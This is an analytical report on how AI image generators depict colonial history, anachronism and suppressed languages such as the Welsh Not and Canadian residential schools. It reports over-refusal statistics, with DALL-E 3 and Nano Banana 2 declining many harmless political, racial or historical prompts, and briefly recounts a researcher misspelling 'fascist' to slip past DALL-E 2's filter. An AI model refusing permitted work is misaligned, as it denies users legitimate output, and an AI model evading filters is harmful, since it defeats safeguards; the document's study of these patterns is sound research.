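The score also treats every word as equally harmful. A Swiss lawyer in front of a snowy mountain and an Egyptian lawyer in front of a pyramid are equally stereotyped, but the Egyptian picture repeats an old European habit of treating Egypt as a ruin. That view was used to justify ruling the country, as tourists' ideas of Switzerland seldom have been.

The audit has no prompts for scenes from colonial history. The nearest subjects, such as politics, policing and immigration, concern the present. The only African pairings are Egypt in Arabic, Morocco in Arabic and French, and Cameroon in French, so Cameroon is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa. Mexico is the only country in Latin America. The audit includes no African language except Arabic, and no Indigenous language of the Americas, Australia or the Pacific.

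The researchers originally chose some country-language pairings, including French for Morocco and Cameroon and Russian for Ukraine, to study the linguistic legacy of empire. They left that analysis out of the paper but published the most distinctive words for each pairing. Imagen's lists for Morocco in the two languages share nine of their top ten words, including djellabas, caftans, mint and spice. In this small comparison, asking in the former coloniser's language hardly changed which clichés the rewriter added.

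A historical prompt could produce different rewrites. "A school in Cairo in 1910" includes a date as well as a place, and the rewriter might leave out the pyramids or add camels and a British officer. Urman and colleagues released their prompts and code, so anyone could run the same test on scenes of conquest, mission schools or plantations. They would need to use current systems, since OpenAI has replaced the models in the audit and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for Images 2.6.

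### What the systems refused to draw

Sometimes the user gets no picture. In the audit, Imagen produced an image for every prompt, while DALL-E 3 never produced one for 152 of the 8,960 prompts and GPT-Image never did for 105. Almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals were of political prompts. Urman and colleagues report that it refused 72% of political prompts for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (with prompts in Ukrainian) and 50% for Russia, but less than 17% for each of the English-speaking countries.

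Each pairing had only 20 political prompts. The researchers asked DALL-E 3 for five pictures per prompt, so 72% probably means that 72 of 100 pictures were never produced. Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so how democratic a country is doesn't fully explain the refusals. Both face a larger neighbour that claims some or all of their territory, and a filter may have learned to treat any mention of their politics as risky. The prompts were also in different languages, so the cause could be the language, the country or both. GPT-Image's refusals were fewer and less uneven, and mainly involved prompts about policing, immigration and politics.

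A country's name can be enough to trigger a filter. Alsudais had to drop South Sudan from the study of nationalities because OpenAI's system flagged prompts that named it, and later dropped Sudan and Myanmar too. The prompts described only everyday activities. All three countries were once under British rule, but their recent civil wars are the more likely reason. Alsudais also suspects that, for some countries at war, the system drew people in the general style of the region instead of refusing, which would be harder to notice.

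Newer systems differ greatly in how often they fail to return a picture. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. *IMPLICIT-Bench* notes that the refused prompts it lists contained no slurs, sex or violence, and attributes the refusals to the combination of a group's name with a request to describe it.

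Some of these may not have been safety refusals. "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook" reads more like an essay question than a scene to draw, and Nano Banana 2 sometimes replied to such prompts with text. It also returned nothing for a prompt about a bartender "being described" after taking an order. We can't use a rate based on such awkward wording to estimate how often the system would refuse a clear request for, say, a Persian school in 1900.

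*CuRe* (2025), using a different set of prompts, found that DALL-E 3 produced only 33.5% of the requested pictures of people, compared with about 95% or more for architecture, celebrations, fashion and food. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8% of the pictures of people, so the prompts were not impossible to draw. A system that behaved like DALL-E 3 would show a culture's buildings and food much more readily than its people.

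### Filters and colonial violence

Hellmann argues that a filter might block the pictures with the most colonial bias but could also remove "uncomfortable truths" such as colonial violence. Hellmann did not test this, and no published study seems to have measured how often image generators refuse to generate accurate scenes of colonial violence.

A museum could display a realistic picture of a lynching or a slave auction, and someone else could use the same picture to mock the victims' descendants. The prompt and the picture give little evidence of how the user will use it, so a filter that checks only those two things can't allow the picture for the museum without also allowing it for mockery.

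Filters may also favour the colonisers' account, even if nobody designed them to. They detect visible signs of harm, such as blood, nudity, weapons or injured children, so they may block a picture of a massacre but allow one of grateful villagers greeting a governor, which may be more misleading. Midjourney, for example, allowed the pictures of Black slave traders in Africa Is a Country, but when researchers tried to upload human zoo photographs, which record real abuse, it rejected about a quarter of them.

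OpenAI tried to make its rules more precise when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, and its head of model behaviour explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. An earlier model had refused requests such as making someone's eyes "look more Asian", which implied that looking Asian was offensive. The new policy also allowed hate symbols in some educational and cultural settings, since a total ban could prevent serious discussion. The company kept stricter rules for anyone under 18, which could still affect scenes of colonial schools.

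OpenAI has published much more about the harmful pictures its safeguards miss than about the legitimate ones they block. For Images 2.5, it tested the safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. On the prompts for violence and gore, the main version returned an acceptable picture 83.1% of the time, blocked 16.3% of attempts and let through a forbidden picture in 0.64%. The system card doesn't report how often the safeguards blocked harmless or educational requests by mistake.

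*OVERT* (2025) tests for that kind of mistake with prompts that look risky but are harmless. Its categories include violence and discrimination, but a language model wrote the prompts for both from templates. One prompt is for a picture of a Buddhist monk running into a brick wall, to illustrate that Buddhists can't walk through walls. A model could pass many tests like this and still refuse to show a flogging on a plantation. A historical version would need prompts based on documented events, and historians to judge whether each picture left out the violence.

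Counting refusals would not be enough, because the 83.1% of pictures that were acceptable probably include some in which the system toned down the violence. Toning it down is right when someone wants gore for its own sake, but a pupil who asks for a picture of a massacre and gets soldiers standing near a village may think that is what happened. A refusal at least shows the pupil that something is missing, so they can look for a photograph or a witness's account instead.

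## Period style, anachronism and the choice of a demographic yardstick

An image generator can also mislead through the style of its pictures. When someone asks Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for a person laughing with a friend in the 17th century, the result usually looks like an old print, although the prompt didn't mention prints. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used HistVis, a set of 30,000 generated pictures they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, to measure how often this happens. They also searched the pictures for objects from the wrong period and studied the race and gender of the people shown.

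Every HistVis prompt has the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", with no place or event named. The 100 activities include praying, ironing clothes and plowing a field. The ten periods are the 17th to 21st centuries and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each made ten pictures for every prompt, for a total of 30,000. Since the activities are the same in every period, consistent differences between periods must come from what the model associates with the date.

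### Engravings nobody asked for

To measure style, the researchers trained a program on pictures from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, to tell drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs apart. It labelled about 90% of the test pictures correctly. Photographs with almost no colour went into a sixth class, monochrome. The style-dominance score is then

style dominance = pictures in the most common style ÷ all the model's pictures for that period

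SDXL made 1,000 pictures of the 17th century, and the program labelled 947 of them as engravings. This would give a score of about 0.95. The researchers report 0.93 in their main results and don't explain the difference. A model that used all six styles equally would score 0.17.

| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for a "photorealistic image" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.88 painting | 0.86 painting | 0.93 engraving | 0.83 engraving |
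| 19th century | 0.58 painting | 0.64 painting | 0.61 engraving | 0.51 engraving |
| 1930s | 0.77 monochrome | 0.79 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome | 0.51 painting |
| 1990s | 0.95 photograph | 0.96 photograph | 0.50 illustration | 0.56 illustration |
| 21st century | 0.84 photograph | 0.94 photograph | 0.83 illustration | 0.90 illustration |

Given identical prompts, SDXL usually showed the 17th century in engravings and the later Stable Diffusion 3 in paintings, although both models came from Stability AI. European artists of the time made plenty of both, so neither style is an error, but the choice of style came from the models.

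People take a black-and-white photograph as a sign that someone was there with a camera, and an engraving as a sign that a printmaker of the time worked from a sketch or a report. A generated picture can have the same look with no such source behind it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an online community that makes pictures of invented events, such as an earthquake in 2001, and notes that models can imitate the grainy mobile-phone photographs of that decade. SDXL adds a period look even when the user hasn't asked for one. A teacher who wants an illustration for a lesson on the slave trade could therefore get a picture that pupils mistake for a source from the time.

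The style of an engraving is especially misleading for scenes of conquest. Many Europeans of the 16th and 17th centuries learned what the Americas looked like from engravings, and Theodor de Bry, who published some of the best-known ones, never crossed the Atlantic. A generated engraving of a conquest would imitate pictures that were often second-hand.

Some of what looks like the 18th century in a generated picture may also come from fiction, such as costume dramas. In Inside IT's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026), Roland Meyer, a media scholar in Zurich, points out that developers train commercial models on film stills, advertisements and stock photographs as well as historical documents, and that the models don't treat these as different kinds of picture.

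Before HistVis, Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, described the link between period and medium but did not quantify it. Offert asked DALL-E 2 for a colour photo of a fascist parade in 1935, misspelling "fascist" to get past the filter. The picture had the vivid reds and muted browns of early Kodachrome colour film, though the prompt hadn't mentioned Kodachrome. Offert could remove such looks only by adding many keywords, and argues that they confine fascism to a "black-and-white media prison" from which it seems unable to return.

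Colonial rule can look equally remote. In all three HistVis models, monochrome was the most common style for the 1950s, the decade of the Mau Mau uprising against British rule in Kenya, though its lead in FLUX.1 was narrow.

HistVis can't show how often models default to sepia, as Sora did in its portrait of a Māori man. Its program counts a photograph as monochrome only if it scores below 10 on a measure of colourfulness, and a picture with a strong brown tint could score higher. The program labelled about 31% of Stable Diffusion 3's 19th-century pictures as colour photographs, which hardly existed at the time, but some of those pictures may have been sepia.

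The researchers tried to remove SDXL's defaults by changing the prompt to "A photorealistic image of [activity] in the [historical period]" and adding the negative prompt "black and white image". A diffusion model typically uses its noise estimate for the negative prompt in place of the estimate without a prompt, so each step moves the picture away from what the negative prompt describes.

Most of SDXL's pictures of the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries were still engravings. For the 1930s, paintings replaced black-and-white photographs as the most common style, although the prompt asked for photorealism.

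The prompt wording may be partly responsible. When the researchers asked for "photorealistic" pictures of the 21st century, the share of illustrations rose from 83% to 90%, which a bias toward old media can't explain. People use "photorealistic" mostly for paintings and computer graphics and seldom in captions for real photographs, so the word may have steered SDXL away from photographs. "A colour photograph" might have worked better. The researchers tested only this rewording, and only on SDXL, so the defaults may be easier to remove than their results suggest.

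### Mobile phones in 1936

An AI-generated picture can look old and still contain modern objects. *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI* (Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén, 2025) examines how Stable Diffusion pictures Scandinavia in the 1930s. According to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, prompts such as "women talking on the phone" produced believable black-and-white photographs of people in period clothes with mobile phones. The researchers also asked for Karen Blixen on safari. The model showed the Danish writer, who had run a coffee farm in colonial Kenya, as a passive woman leaning against a car, although real photographs show her taking an active part in the hunt.

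De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić automated the search for anachronisms. For each prompt, GPT-4o first lists objects that might wrongly appear, about nine on average, and writes a yes-or-no question for each. For a person listening to music in the 18th century, one question is whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can interpret images, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, then answer every question about the generated picture. If at least two answer yes, the object counts as present, and a picture with even one such object counts as anachronistic.

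By this method, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate of anachronisms, at about 15% of its pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries, 20% for the 19th century and 25% for the 1930s. FLUX.1's rate was 12–13% for each century, and SDXL's was about 5% or less.

Many errors came from the activity in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 put modern equipment in all ten of its pictures of someone ironing in the 17th century, so "ironing" must have had more influence than the date. A few of the activities were worded in ways that make anachronisms likely. For example, "communicating using a device" is an odd way to describe sending a letter. Prompts about plowing and praying would probably have produced lower rates of anachronism.

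SDXL had the lowest rate of anachronisms and the strongest preference for engravings. If both results are right, its pictures of the early centuries are the most likely to be mistaken for historical documents, because they look old and contain few obvious mistakes. But the three models that answer the questions may be worse at recognising objects in engravings, which could make SDXL's anachronism rate look too low. The researchers compared the method with human judgments only on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, so they couldn't have detected this problem.

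In that comparison, the method's answers matched those of people recruited online 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most of the pictures probably had no anachronism. If people had found anachronisms in 20% of the pictures, a program that always answered "no" would have matched them 80% of the time. The researchers don't report how many anachronisms people found.

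The researchers collected three answers for each of 1,800 pictures, 5,400 in all, but kept only 2,040 after removing unreliable participants. If the remaining answers cover all the pictures, each picture has little more than one on average, so many of the "majority" judgments must have come from one person. Stable Diffusion 3 clearly produces anachronisms, but its true rates could be well above or below 20% and 25%.

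### Can other models catch the errors?

An AI model that checks generated pictures for a museum or a teacher has to recognise an object and also detect that it is out of place. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on both abilities in *AnachroBench*. They used an image generator to insert objects invented or first widely adopted after 1930, such as drones, golf carts and traffic cones, into real photographs taken between 1870 and 1929. They kept 1,600 edited photographs that two annotators had approved and paired each with its original. They asked each model whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period.

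| Model | Correct about the object in both pictures (range across countries) | Edited scenes judged inconsistent after recognising the object |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78–96% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57–69% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79–92% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70–82% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88–96% | 22.8% |
| People (smaller sample) | 95–100% | 88.9% |

For most countries, Llama 3.2 was the best model at recognising objects. But even when it recognised the object, it accepted more than three-quarters of the scenes as consistent with the period. Most of the other open models accepted more than half.

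De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 to check HistVis. Their method largely avoids this weakness because its questions are mostly about particular objects, but its success depends on whether GPT-4o listed the right object in advance.

The weaker results don't always mean that a model lacks knowledge of history. Park and colleagues chose 84 difficult pairs of pictures and asked GPT-4o whether each picture fitted its setting. It judged both pictures correctly in 10.7% of the pairs. When the question also named the object and gave the date when it was invented or became common, GPT-4o judged both correctly in 92.9%. Because this added note supplied both the name and the date, the test can't show whether GPT-4o didn't know the date or hadn't considered the object. The note didn't improve Llama 3.2's results.

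Google's Gemini 2.5 models are good enough for a first check of obvious objects. Gemini models helped build the test, which might have given them an advantage, but they also did best when OpenAI's image generator inserted the objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro still misjudged at least one picture in 12–23% of the pairs, depending on the country. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

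The test is less informative about colonial scenes. Its photographs come from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Russia, Korea, China and Japan. Korea, which Japan annexed in 1910, is the only one that was a colony for part of the period, and none of the photographs come from Africa, South Asia or the Pacific. An automatic filter also removed pictures showing violence or injured people.

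The inserted objects would be out of place anywhere in the world before 1930. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they left out objects whose dates vary by region. A bicycle is unremarkable on a Paris street in 1895 but might be an anachronism in a village far up the Congo. A model could detect that only if it had information about when bicycles reached the village as well as when they were invented.

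*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed knowledge with 600 multiple-choice questions about Indian artefacts. The best model, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7% correctly. It scored 92.1% on identifying materials that didn't exist when an object was made, but only 37.2% on putting four artefacts in chronological order, where random guessing would score 4.2%. The model would probably flag a plastic chair at a Mughal court but might miss a throne from the wrong century. The test included no European artefacts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is worse at Indian than European history.

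### Comparing people with a world average

The demographic part of HistVis compares the people in the pictures with an estimate of who would plausibly have been doing each activity. FairFace, the classifier that Wan and colleagues used for DoFaiR, assigns a gender and a race to each face. GPT-4o estimates the percentages for the same activity and period, and the researchers subtract:

overrepresentation = share in the pictures − estimated share

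A negative result means the group is underrepresented by that amount. In FLUX.1's pictures of agriculture, the share of white people was 58 percentage points above the estimate, while the share of East Asian people was 29 points below it. For cooking and dining, the share of men was 19 points above the estimate.

DoFaiR's entries list the groups documented at a named event. HistVis can't use such records because its prompts don't specify a location. The researchers instead told GPT-4o to base its estimates on "global historical context" and not to focus on a region such as Europe. The result is close to a world average, which doesn't describe any particular society.

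Suppose that 90% of the people on an 18th-century Caribbean sugar island were enslaved Africans, and that GPT-4o's world estimate for farm work is 15% Black. A model that drew 15% of the island's field workers as Black would match the estimate but leave out most of the people who did the work. Drawing 90% of them as Black would be much closer to the truth, but measured against the estimate it would appear to overrepresent Black people by 75 percentage points. HistVis avoids this mistake because none of its prompts names an island, but its estimates would be the wrong standard for any prompt that did.

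The researchers checked GPT-4o's estimates against published statistics on education, agriculture and work. The average error was only 4.6 percentage points, but for the 19th century it was 17 points for Europe's share and 12.5 for Asia's. They had too little data to check the estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries, when the Atlantic slave trade was at its height.

These statistics are also for continents, because the source had none for race. A planter in Jamaica and the people he enslaved would all count as North American. An accurate estimate of each continent's share therefore doesn't show that the estimates for race are accurate.

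Using Llama 3.2 for the estimates gave almost the same results, with white people 58.5 points above the estimate in agriculture. But the two models were probably trained on much of the same text, so they could share mistakes.

The face classifier, FairFace, may also be unreliable on engravings, because it learned mainly from modern photographs and an engraving shows skin as black lines on pale paper. About 95% of SDXL's 17th-century pictures were engravings, so a finding that most of the people in them were white is doubtful. A second classifier gave the same race as FairFace in 90.8% of a sample, but both could misclassify engravings in the same way. The problem is smaller for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, whose 17th-century pictures were mostly paintings.

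Even a perfect face classifier couldn't determine what race meant in a particular colony. Colonial law could class someone as non-white because of a grandparent, whatever they looked like. The list that the researchers gave GPT-4o, like FairFace's, had no category for most Indigenous peoples, so the test can't measure whether a model erases Indigenous people from their own land. The list also had "Asian" alongside "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian", and left out "Latino", which FairFace includes.

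The yardstick can reveal gaps too large for these errors to explain. Even if the estimate for white farmers were wrong by 17 points, the gap for FLUX.1 would still be about 40 points. White people have never made up most of the world's farmers, so FLUX.1 tends to draw white farmers when the prompt doesn't name a place.

The differences between activities are harder to interpret. FLUX.1 overrepresented white people most in art, by 68 points, and much less in religion (24) and urban life (19). People whom FairFace classed as Middle Eastern were about 20 points above the estimate in religion, urban life and physical recreation, but only slightly above it in commerce, which includes bargaining and market stalls. FLUX.1 may have learned to associate them with prayer and crowded streets from European paintings of the "Orient", in which both were favourite subjects, but this would not easily explain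 the results for recreation and commerce. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest only that the patterns may reflect correlations in the training data.

Proportions also leave out who had power over whom. A plantation scene could have the right numbers of Black and white people and still show the Black people as the owners, as Midjourney's pictures did.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call their estimates a "coarse approximation" of historical accuracy that can't replace historical records or expert judgment. They also say they don't want to prescribe a "correct" way to depict the past.

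A test of colonial scenes would need local records to compare the pictures with, and prompts that give a place, a date and a role, such as field workers in Barbados in 1780. Those records are biased too. Colonial officials listed enslaved people as property, chose the racial categories themselves and often had to guess how many people lived beyond their control. Historians know about many of these problems and can correct for some of them, but they can't do that for an estimate that GPT-4o gives without sources.

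## Picturing the suppression of languages

Teachers in many countries have punished children for speaking their home language. This is a form of language oppression, the use of law, schooling, punishment or stigma to make people give up their language. An image generator asked for such a scene has to show a rule about speech in a silent picture. It also has to choose a school, and schools differed in what they did to children and why. Wales and Canada are two well-documented cases.

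### The Welsh Not

In the nineteenth century, some teachers in Wales gave a token, often a small piece of wood, to a pupil they caught speaking Welsh. The pupil could pass it to anyone else who spoke Welsh, and the teacher usually punished whoever had it at the end of the day. The token is now known as the Welsh Not, but people at the time more often called it the Welsh Note, and sometimes the Welsh Lump or Welsh Stick.

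In *Welsh Not* (2024), the historian Martin Johnes traces the practice back to the 1790s, when a traveller in Flintshire saw schools hang a piece of lead around the neck of a child caught speaking Welsh. Most of the evidence comes from the early and middle nineteenth century. It covers nearly all of Wales, but there is less from Glamorgan and Monmouthshire, where more people already spoke English. A few schools still used a token in the 1870s and 1880s.

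Individual teachers, many of them Welsh, introduced the Welsh Not, mostly on their own initiative. They believed that children would learn English faster if they couldn't use Welsh, and parents generally accepted the practice. No law required the token or banned Welsh from schools. When a councillor claimed that the government had once made speaking Welsh in school illegal, Johnes told the Monmouthshire Beacon that it never had been.

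The councillor had blamed the Blue Books, a government report of 1847 that is notorious in Wales for disparaging the Welsh language and Welsh morals. But the report criticised the token and recommended using Welsh in lessons. Its authors wanted English to spread, but saw that children couldn't learn it from teachers they didn't understand.

One of the report's commissioners met a boy wearing a "Welsh stick" at Llandyrnog in Denbighshire. He described a version of the custom in which the token circulated all week and the teacher then flogged whoever held it last. He said some children crept up to classmates' houses to catch them speaking Welsh to their parents. Some teachers hit every child who had held the token. Others made the last holder write lines, learn Bible passages or stand on one leg with his head up the chimney.

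Historians disagree about how common this was. The commissioners visited well over a thousand schools and mentioned the token only once, and a man who went to school in the Narberth area around 1860 didn't hear of it until many years later. Johnes nevertheless found enough accounts to conclude that schools used it widely in the first half of the century.

People also dispute what the token represents. Adam Price, a former leader of the nationalist party Plaid Cymru, called it the most telling symbol of "cultural imperialism in Wales". Johnes argues that it wasn't directly imperialist, because the state never sanctioned it, but that it did result from the unequal power of the two languages. He also doubts that it contributed much to the decline of Welsh, because the language remained strongest in the rural areas where teachers used the token most. This is a good argument against treating it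 as the main cause, though some people who had worn the token may later have chosen not to teach their children Welsh.

### Residential schools in Canada

Canada's federal government set out to assimilate Indigenous peoples, and for over a century residential schools were central to that policy. The government funded the schools, and churches ran most of them. A 1920 law change allowed officials to compel First Nations children to attend. The last schools closed in the late 1990s.

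The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada travelled the country for six years to hear from former pupils of residential schools before publishing *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015). Officials had taken the pupils from their families, "forcibly if necessary", and the schools had kept them for much of their childhood. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs from 1913 to 1932, said he wanted to "get rid of the Indian problem", according to the news site PressProgress.

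The law could force a child into a school, but the staff decided how to punish the child for speaking an Indigenous language. VICE News quoted William Henry's testimony that a nun at his school in Nova Scotia washed his mouth with soap when she caught him speaking Mi'kmaq. A woman who attended a school in Winnipeg told Ricochet that pupils were punished for speaking Cree, and had to dress alike and keep their hair short. Shame also helped suppress the languages. Mary Courchene, who went to a school in Manitoba, came to hate her own parents because they were Indigenous.

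Few people seriously dispute that schools punished children for speaking their languages, though some still deny that this was part of a wider strategy. People more often argue about what to call it. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada described the policy as "cultural genocide". Some critics think this term is too strong, and others think the word "cultural" makes it too weak.

The Welsh Not and the residential schools both involved punishing children for speaking their language, but they were not equivalent. Most Welsh pupils went home each day to parents who spoke Welsh, and no government had set out to break up their families. Residential schools separated children from their parents, and many of the children died. In 1907, when the doctor Peter Bryce reported on tuberculosis in the schools, the death rate there was 20 times that of the general population, according to The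 Tyee (2025). An image generator that drew the same gloomy classroom for both would hide most of the differences between them.

### Why a language ban is hard to picture

A child speaking Welsh looks the same as a child speaking English. Johnes retells a former pupil's story from the Gwaun valley in Pembrokeshire, where a farm boy arrived late to school in the 1880s and explained in English that the family's donkey had had a small donkey. Someone asked him, "When?" He heard the Welsh word *wen*, meaning white, and answered in Welsh that it was a black one, so he was given the Welsh Not, a token for pupils caught speaking Welsh. A picture could show the boys, the token and the donkey, but not the misheard word that led him to answer in Welsh.

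A language also disappears over a longer period than a single image can show. In *Education, the decline of Welsh and why communities matter more than classrooms*, Johnes estimates that at least 80% of people in Wales spoke Welsh at the start of the nineteenth century. The share fell to about half by 1891 and 19% by 2011. He attributes this mainly to migration from England. In the industrial towns, children from Welsh-speaking homes spoke English when they played with the children of migrants, and later raised their own children in English.

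Some parents also stopped passing on a language they still spoke. In 1926–27, 30% of the secondary-school pupils in Merthyr who spoke English at home had two parents who could speak Welsh. If Johnes is right, much of the loss happened in homes like these, and a picture of one would show only ordinary family life.

A child sent to a residential school in Canada could lose their language within a few years. A picture of the school can't show the effect on the next generation, which appeared only later, when former pupils had children and couldn't speak the language to them or were ashamed to.

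Wycliffe Canada's *What Residential Schools Did to Aboriginal Languages* reprints a 1945 photograph of Cree pupils with a teacher at the All Saints school in Lac La Ronge, Saskatchewan. The caption gives the people, the place and the year, which many colonial photographs lack. But the photograph can't show the rule about language, so a model trained on it and its caption would learn only what a class at that school looked like.

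Written records often leave the rule out too. Johnes found no reference to the Welsh Not in the logbook of the school in the Gwaun valley. The headmaster had mostly written about the weather and poor attendance. The only evidence that he used the token was a letter the former pupil sent to a newspaper about forty years later.

Much of the history therefore rests on testimony, which has its own weaknesses. Johnes suspects that some people who said they had worn the Welsh Not had simply gone to English-speaking schools where teachers hit children for all sorts of things, and that they heard about the token so often in later life that they came to remember wearing it. This is a reason to be cautious about late, isolated memories in Wales, but it gives much less reason to doubt the Canadian testimony. That testimony came from former pupils of many different schools, some of whom had already described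 their experiences in several thousand court cases.

### Gags, chains and classrooms

A picture can't show which language someone is speaking, so an image generator has to use a visible sign for it. Models do this with religion, for example by giving a Christian character a cross. For a suppressed language, the likely signs are a gagged mouth, chains or a classroom with a stern teacher. This and what follows about the pictures are inferences from how models handle other subjects. Testing prompts about language bans would show how often each sign appears.

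A gag stops a person from speaking at all, whereas these schools wanted children to speak English. Banning Welsh could still silence a child who knew no other language, and Johnes thinks teachers may also have wanted silence. One school in Pembrokeshire had a "Talk Not", marked TN, as well as a Welsh Not. A gag also makes it look as if an adult punished the child by force, and leaves out the classmates who listened for Welsh so that they could get rid of the token.

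William Henry remembered having his mouth washed out with soap for speaking Mi'kmaq. The punishment is close to the image of a gag, and it really happened. But adults also washed children's mouths out for swearing, and a viewer would probably assume that was the reason unless a caption explained otherwise. A safety filter might also block the picture because it shows an adult using force on a child.

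Chains in a generated picture would probably come from pictures of slavery, which a model may associate with the word "oppression". The woman from the Winnipeg school said that pupils "were treated like prisoners", so confinement belongs in a picture of a residential school. But the schools held children by law, by distance and by keeping them from their parents. Chains would replace the church and the government with an anonymous captor, and they would be absurd in a picture of a Welsh village school.

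A classroom is the most plausible setting for a picture of language suppression, but it leaves out the most information. An image generator prompted with "colonial school" is likely to show a white teacher and dark-skinned pupils. In Wales, the teacher and pupils were nearly all white, and the teacher might well have grown up speaking Welsh, the language he punished pupils for using. In Canada's residential schools, children lived away from their parents and slept, ate and prayed at the school, which a picture of a classroom can't show.

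Human illustrators also take shortcuts. Johnes notes that modern depictions of the Welsh Not often use a sad-looking child, usually a girl, to convey emotion. A history book published with Welsh Government support in 2021 printed a photograph of a real token next to a drawing of a sad girl wearing one. In Richard Llewellyn's bestselling novel *How Green Was My Valley* (1939), a small girl cries as she drags a shin-length board chalked with a sentence about not speaking Welsh. Llewellyn grew up in London and had no first-hand knowledge of the practice.

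Very few tokens survive, so a model has probably trained on more of these modern illustrations than on photographs of real tokens. It is therefore likely to draw a large board around the neck of an unhappy girl. Such boards may have existed, but most of the evidence suggests that the tokens were smaller and less dramatic.

### A token the size of a domino

Pontgarreg School in Llangrannog, on the west coast of Wales, is a good test of what a faithful picture would need, because both its Welsh Not token and a description of how the school used it survive. The token in Museum Wales' *Welsh not* dates to 1852 and measures 58 by 20 by 12 millimetres, about the size of a domino. Museum Wales' *Note*, which the museum dates to 1925, contains the recollections of John Griffiths, who knew the school when Hugh Davies was its master.

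| Detail | What the evidence gives | What a model would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Its size, and the museum's photograph of it | Its colour and wear, unless the user supplies the photograph |
| Inscription | A token from a chapel in Carmarthenshire has "Welsh N"; others had "W.N" | The lettering, unless the user copies it from the photograph |
| Who held it | Boys, possibly 20 or more in one morning; girls were exempt under Davies | Their ages, faces and clothes |
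| Where it was | Around the neck, according to the museum; Griffiths mentions only boys having it | Whether it was on a string or in a hand |
| What happened | A boy passed it on when he heard someone speak Welsh; Davies caned the last holder | Which moment to show |
| Teacher | Hugh Davies | His age, looks and manner |
| Room | A village school in about 1852 | The windows, desks, light and number of pupils |

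If Griffiths remembered correctly, the image of the sad girl would be inaccurate for this school in Davies's time. His account isn't certain, because he was recalling events from decades earlier, but it is much better evidence than a modern illustration.

The Welsh Not varied between schools, so details from Pontgarreg can't be copied to others. Johnes found a token of an inch and a half at Llanddewi Brefi and one of two feet at Llandysul. A stick from Bala had "NO WELSH" written on it, and one school used a knotted handkerchief. At Newmarket in Flintshire, in about 1870, the teacher put a hoop over the boy's head. Any of these would be accurate in an image prompted by "a Welsh Not", but not in one whose prompt names Pontgarreg.

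The inscription is especially difficult because the token is so small. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide that shows four metres of the classroom, the token would be about 15 pixels long (1,024 × 0.058 ÷ 4) and only 5 pixels wide, so nobody could read the letters. The two-foot token from Llandysul would be 156 pixels long and easy to read.

An image generator that makes the inscription legible will therefore tend to make the token too big. A close-up of a boy's hand would solve this but leave out the teacher and the other pupils. Higher resolution would help only if the viewer zoomed in.

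The lettering matters because some schools used a similar piece of wood, the "Last Note", marked LN, to punish pupils who arrived last. If the letters in a picture are blurred or missing, viewers can't tell whether a child is being punished for speaking Welsh or for being late.

Even a picture that is accurate in every detail might not convey what was happening. For example, a picture could show one boy handing another a small piece of wood while the master looks the other way. Without a caption, it looks like a boy sharing a toy.

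A prompt rewriter could fill in some missing details, but it might also add a disputed interpretation. An entry in LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia written by language models, calls the Welsh Not "a direct instrument of Anglicisation policies", which is close to the view that Johnes rejects. A rewriter working from the same idea could add a British official or a Union Jack to the classroom. The entry shows that a language model can repeat the popular version as fact, though one entry doesn't show how often this would happen.

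### Lettering and the language of the prompt

The inscription on a Welsh Not is short and in English, which helps an image generator, but the name is more of a problem. A text encoder might encode "a boy with a Welsh Not" as a boy who isn't Welsh. Some people in the nineteenth century wrote "Welsh Knot", and a model given that spelling might draw a Celtic knot on a cord, which would look convincing to someone who had never seen a real Welsh Not.

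Lettering in the suppressed language is likely to be harder to generate, because models learn the shapes of letters from pictures that contain them, and far fewer pictures contain Cree text than English. Google advertised legible text in several languages when it introduced Nano Banana Pro, but good results in widely used languages don't show that a model can write Welsh or Cree.

Small mistakes in generated text can change its meaning. In Welsh, *môr* means "sea", but without the circumflex it means "so". Many Cree speakers write in syllabics, in which a character's shape gives the consonant and its direction gives the vowel, so ᐱ is *pi* and ᐸ is *pa*. If a generator drew the right shape facing the wrong way, people who read syllabics would see the error, but most other viewers would not. A useful test would be to have readers of each language transcribe the generated text and count the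 errors, since a general score for image quality would not detect them.

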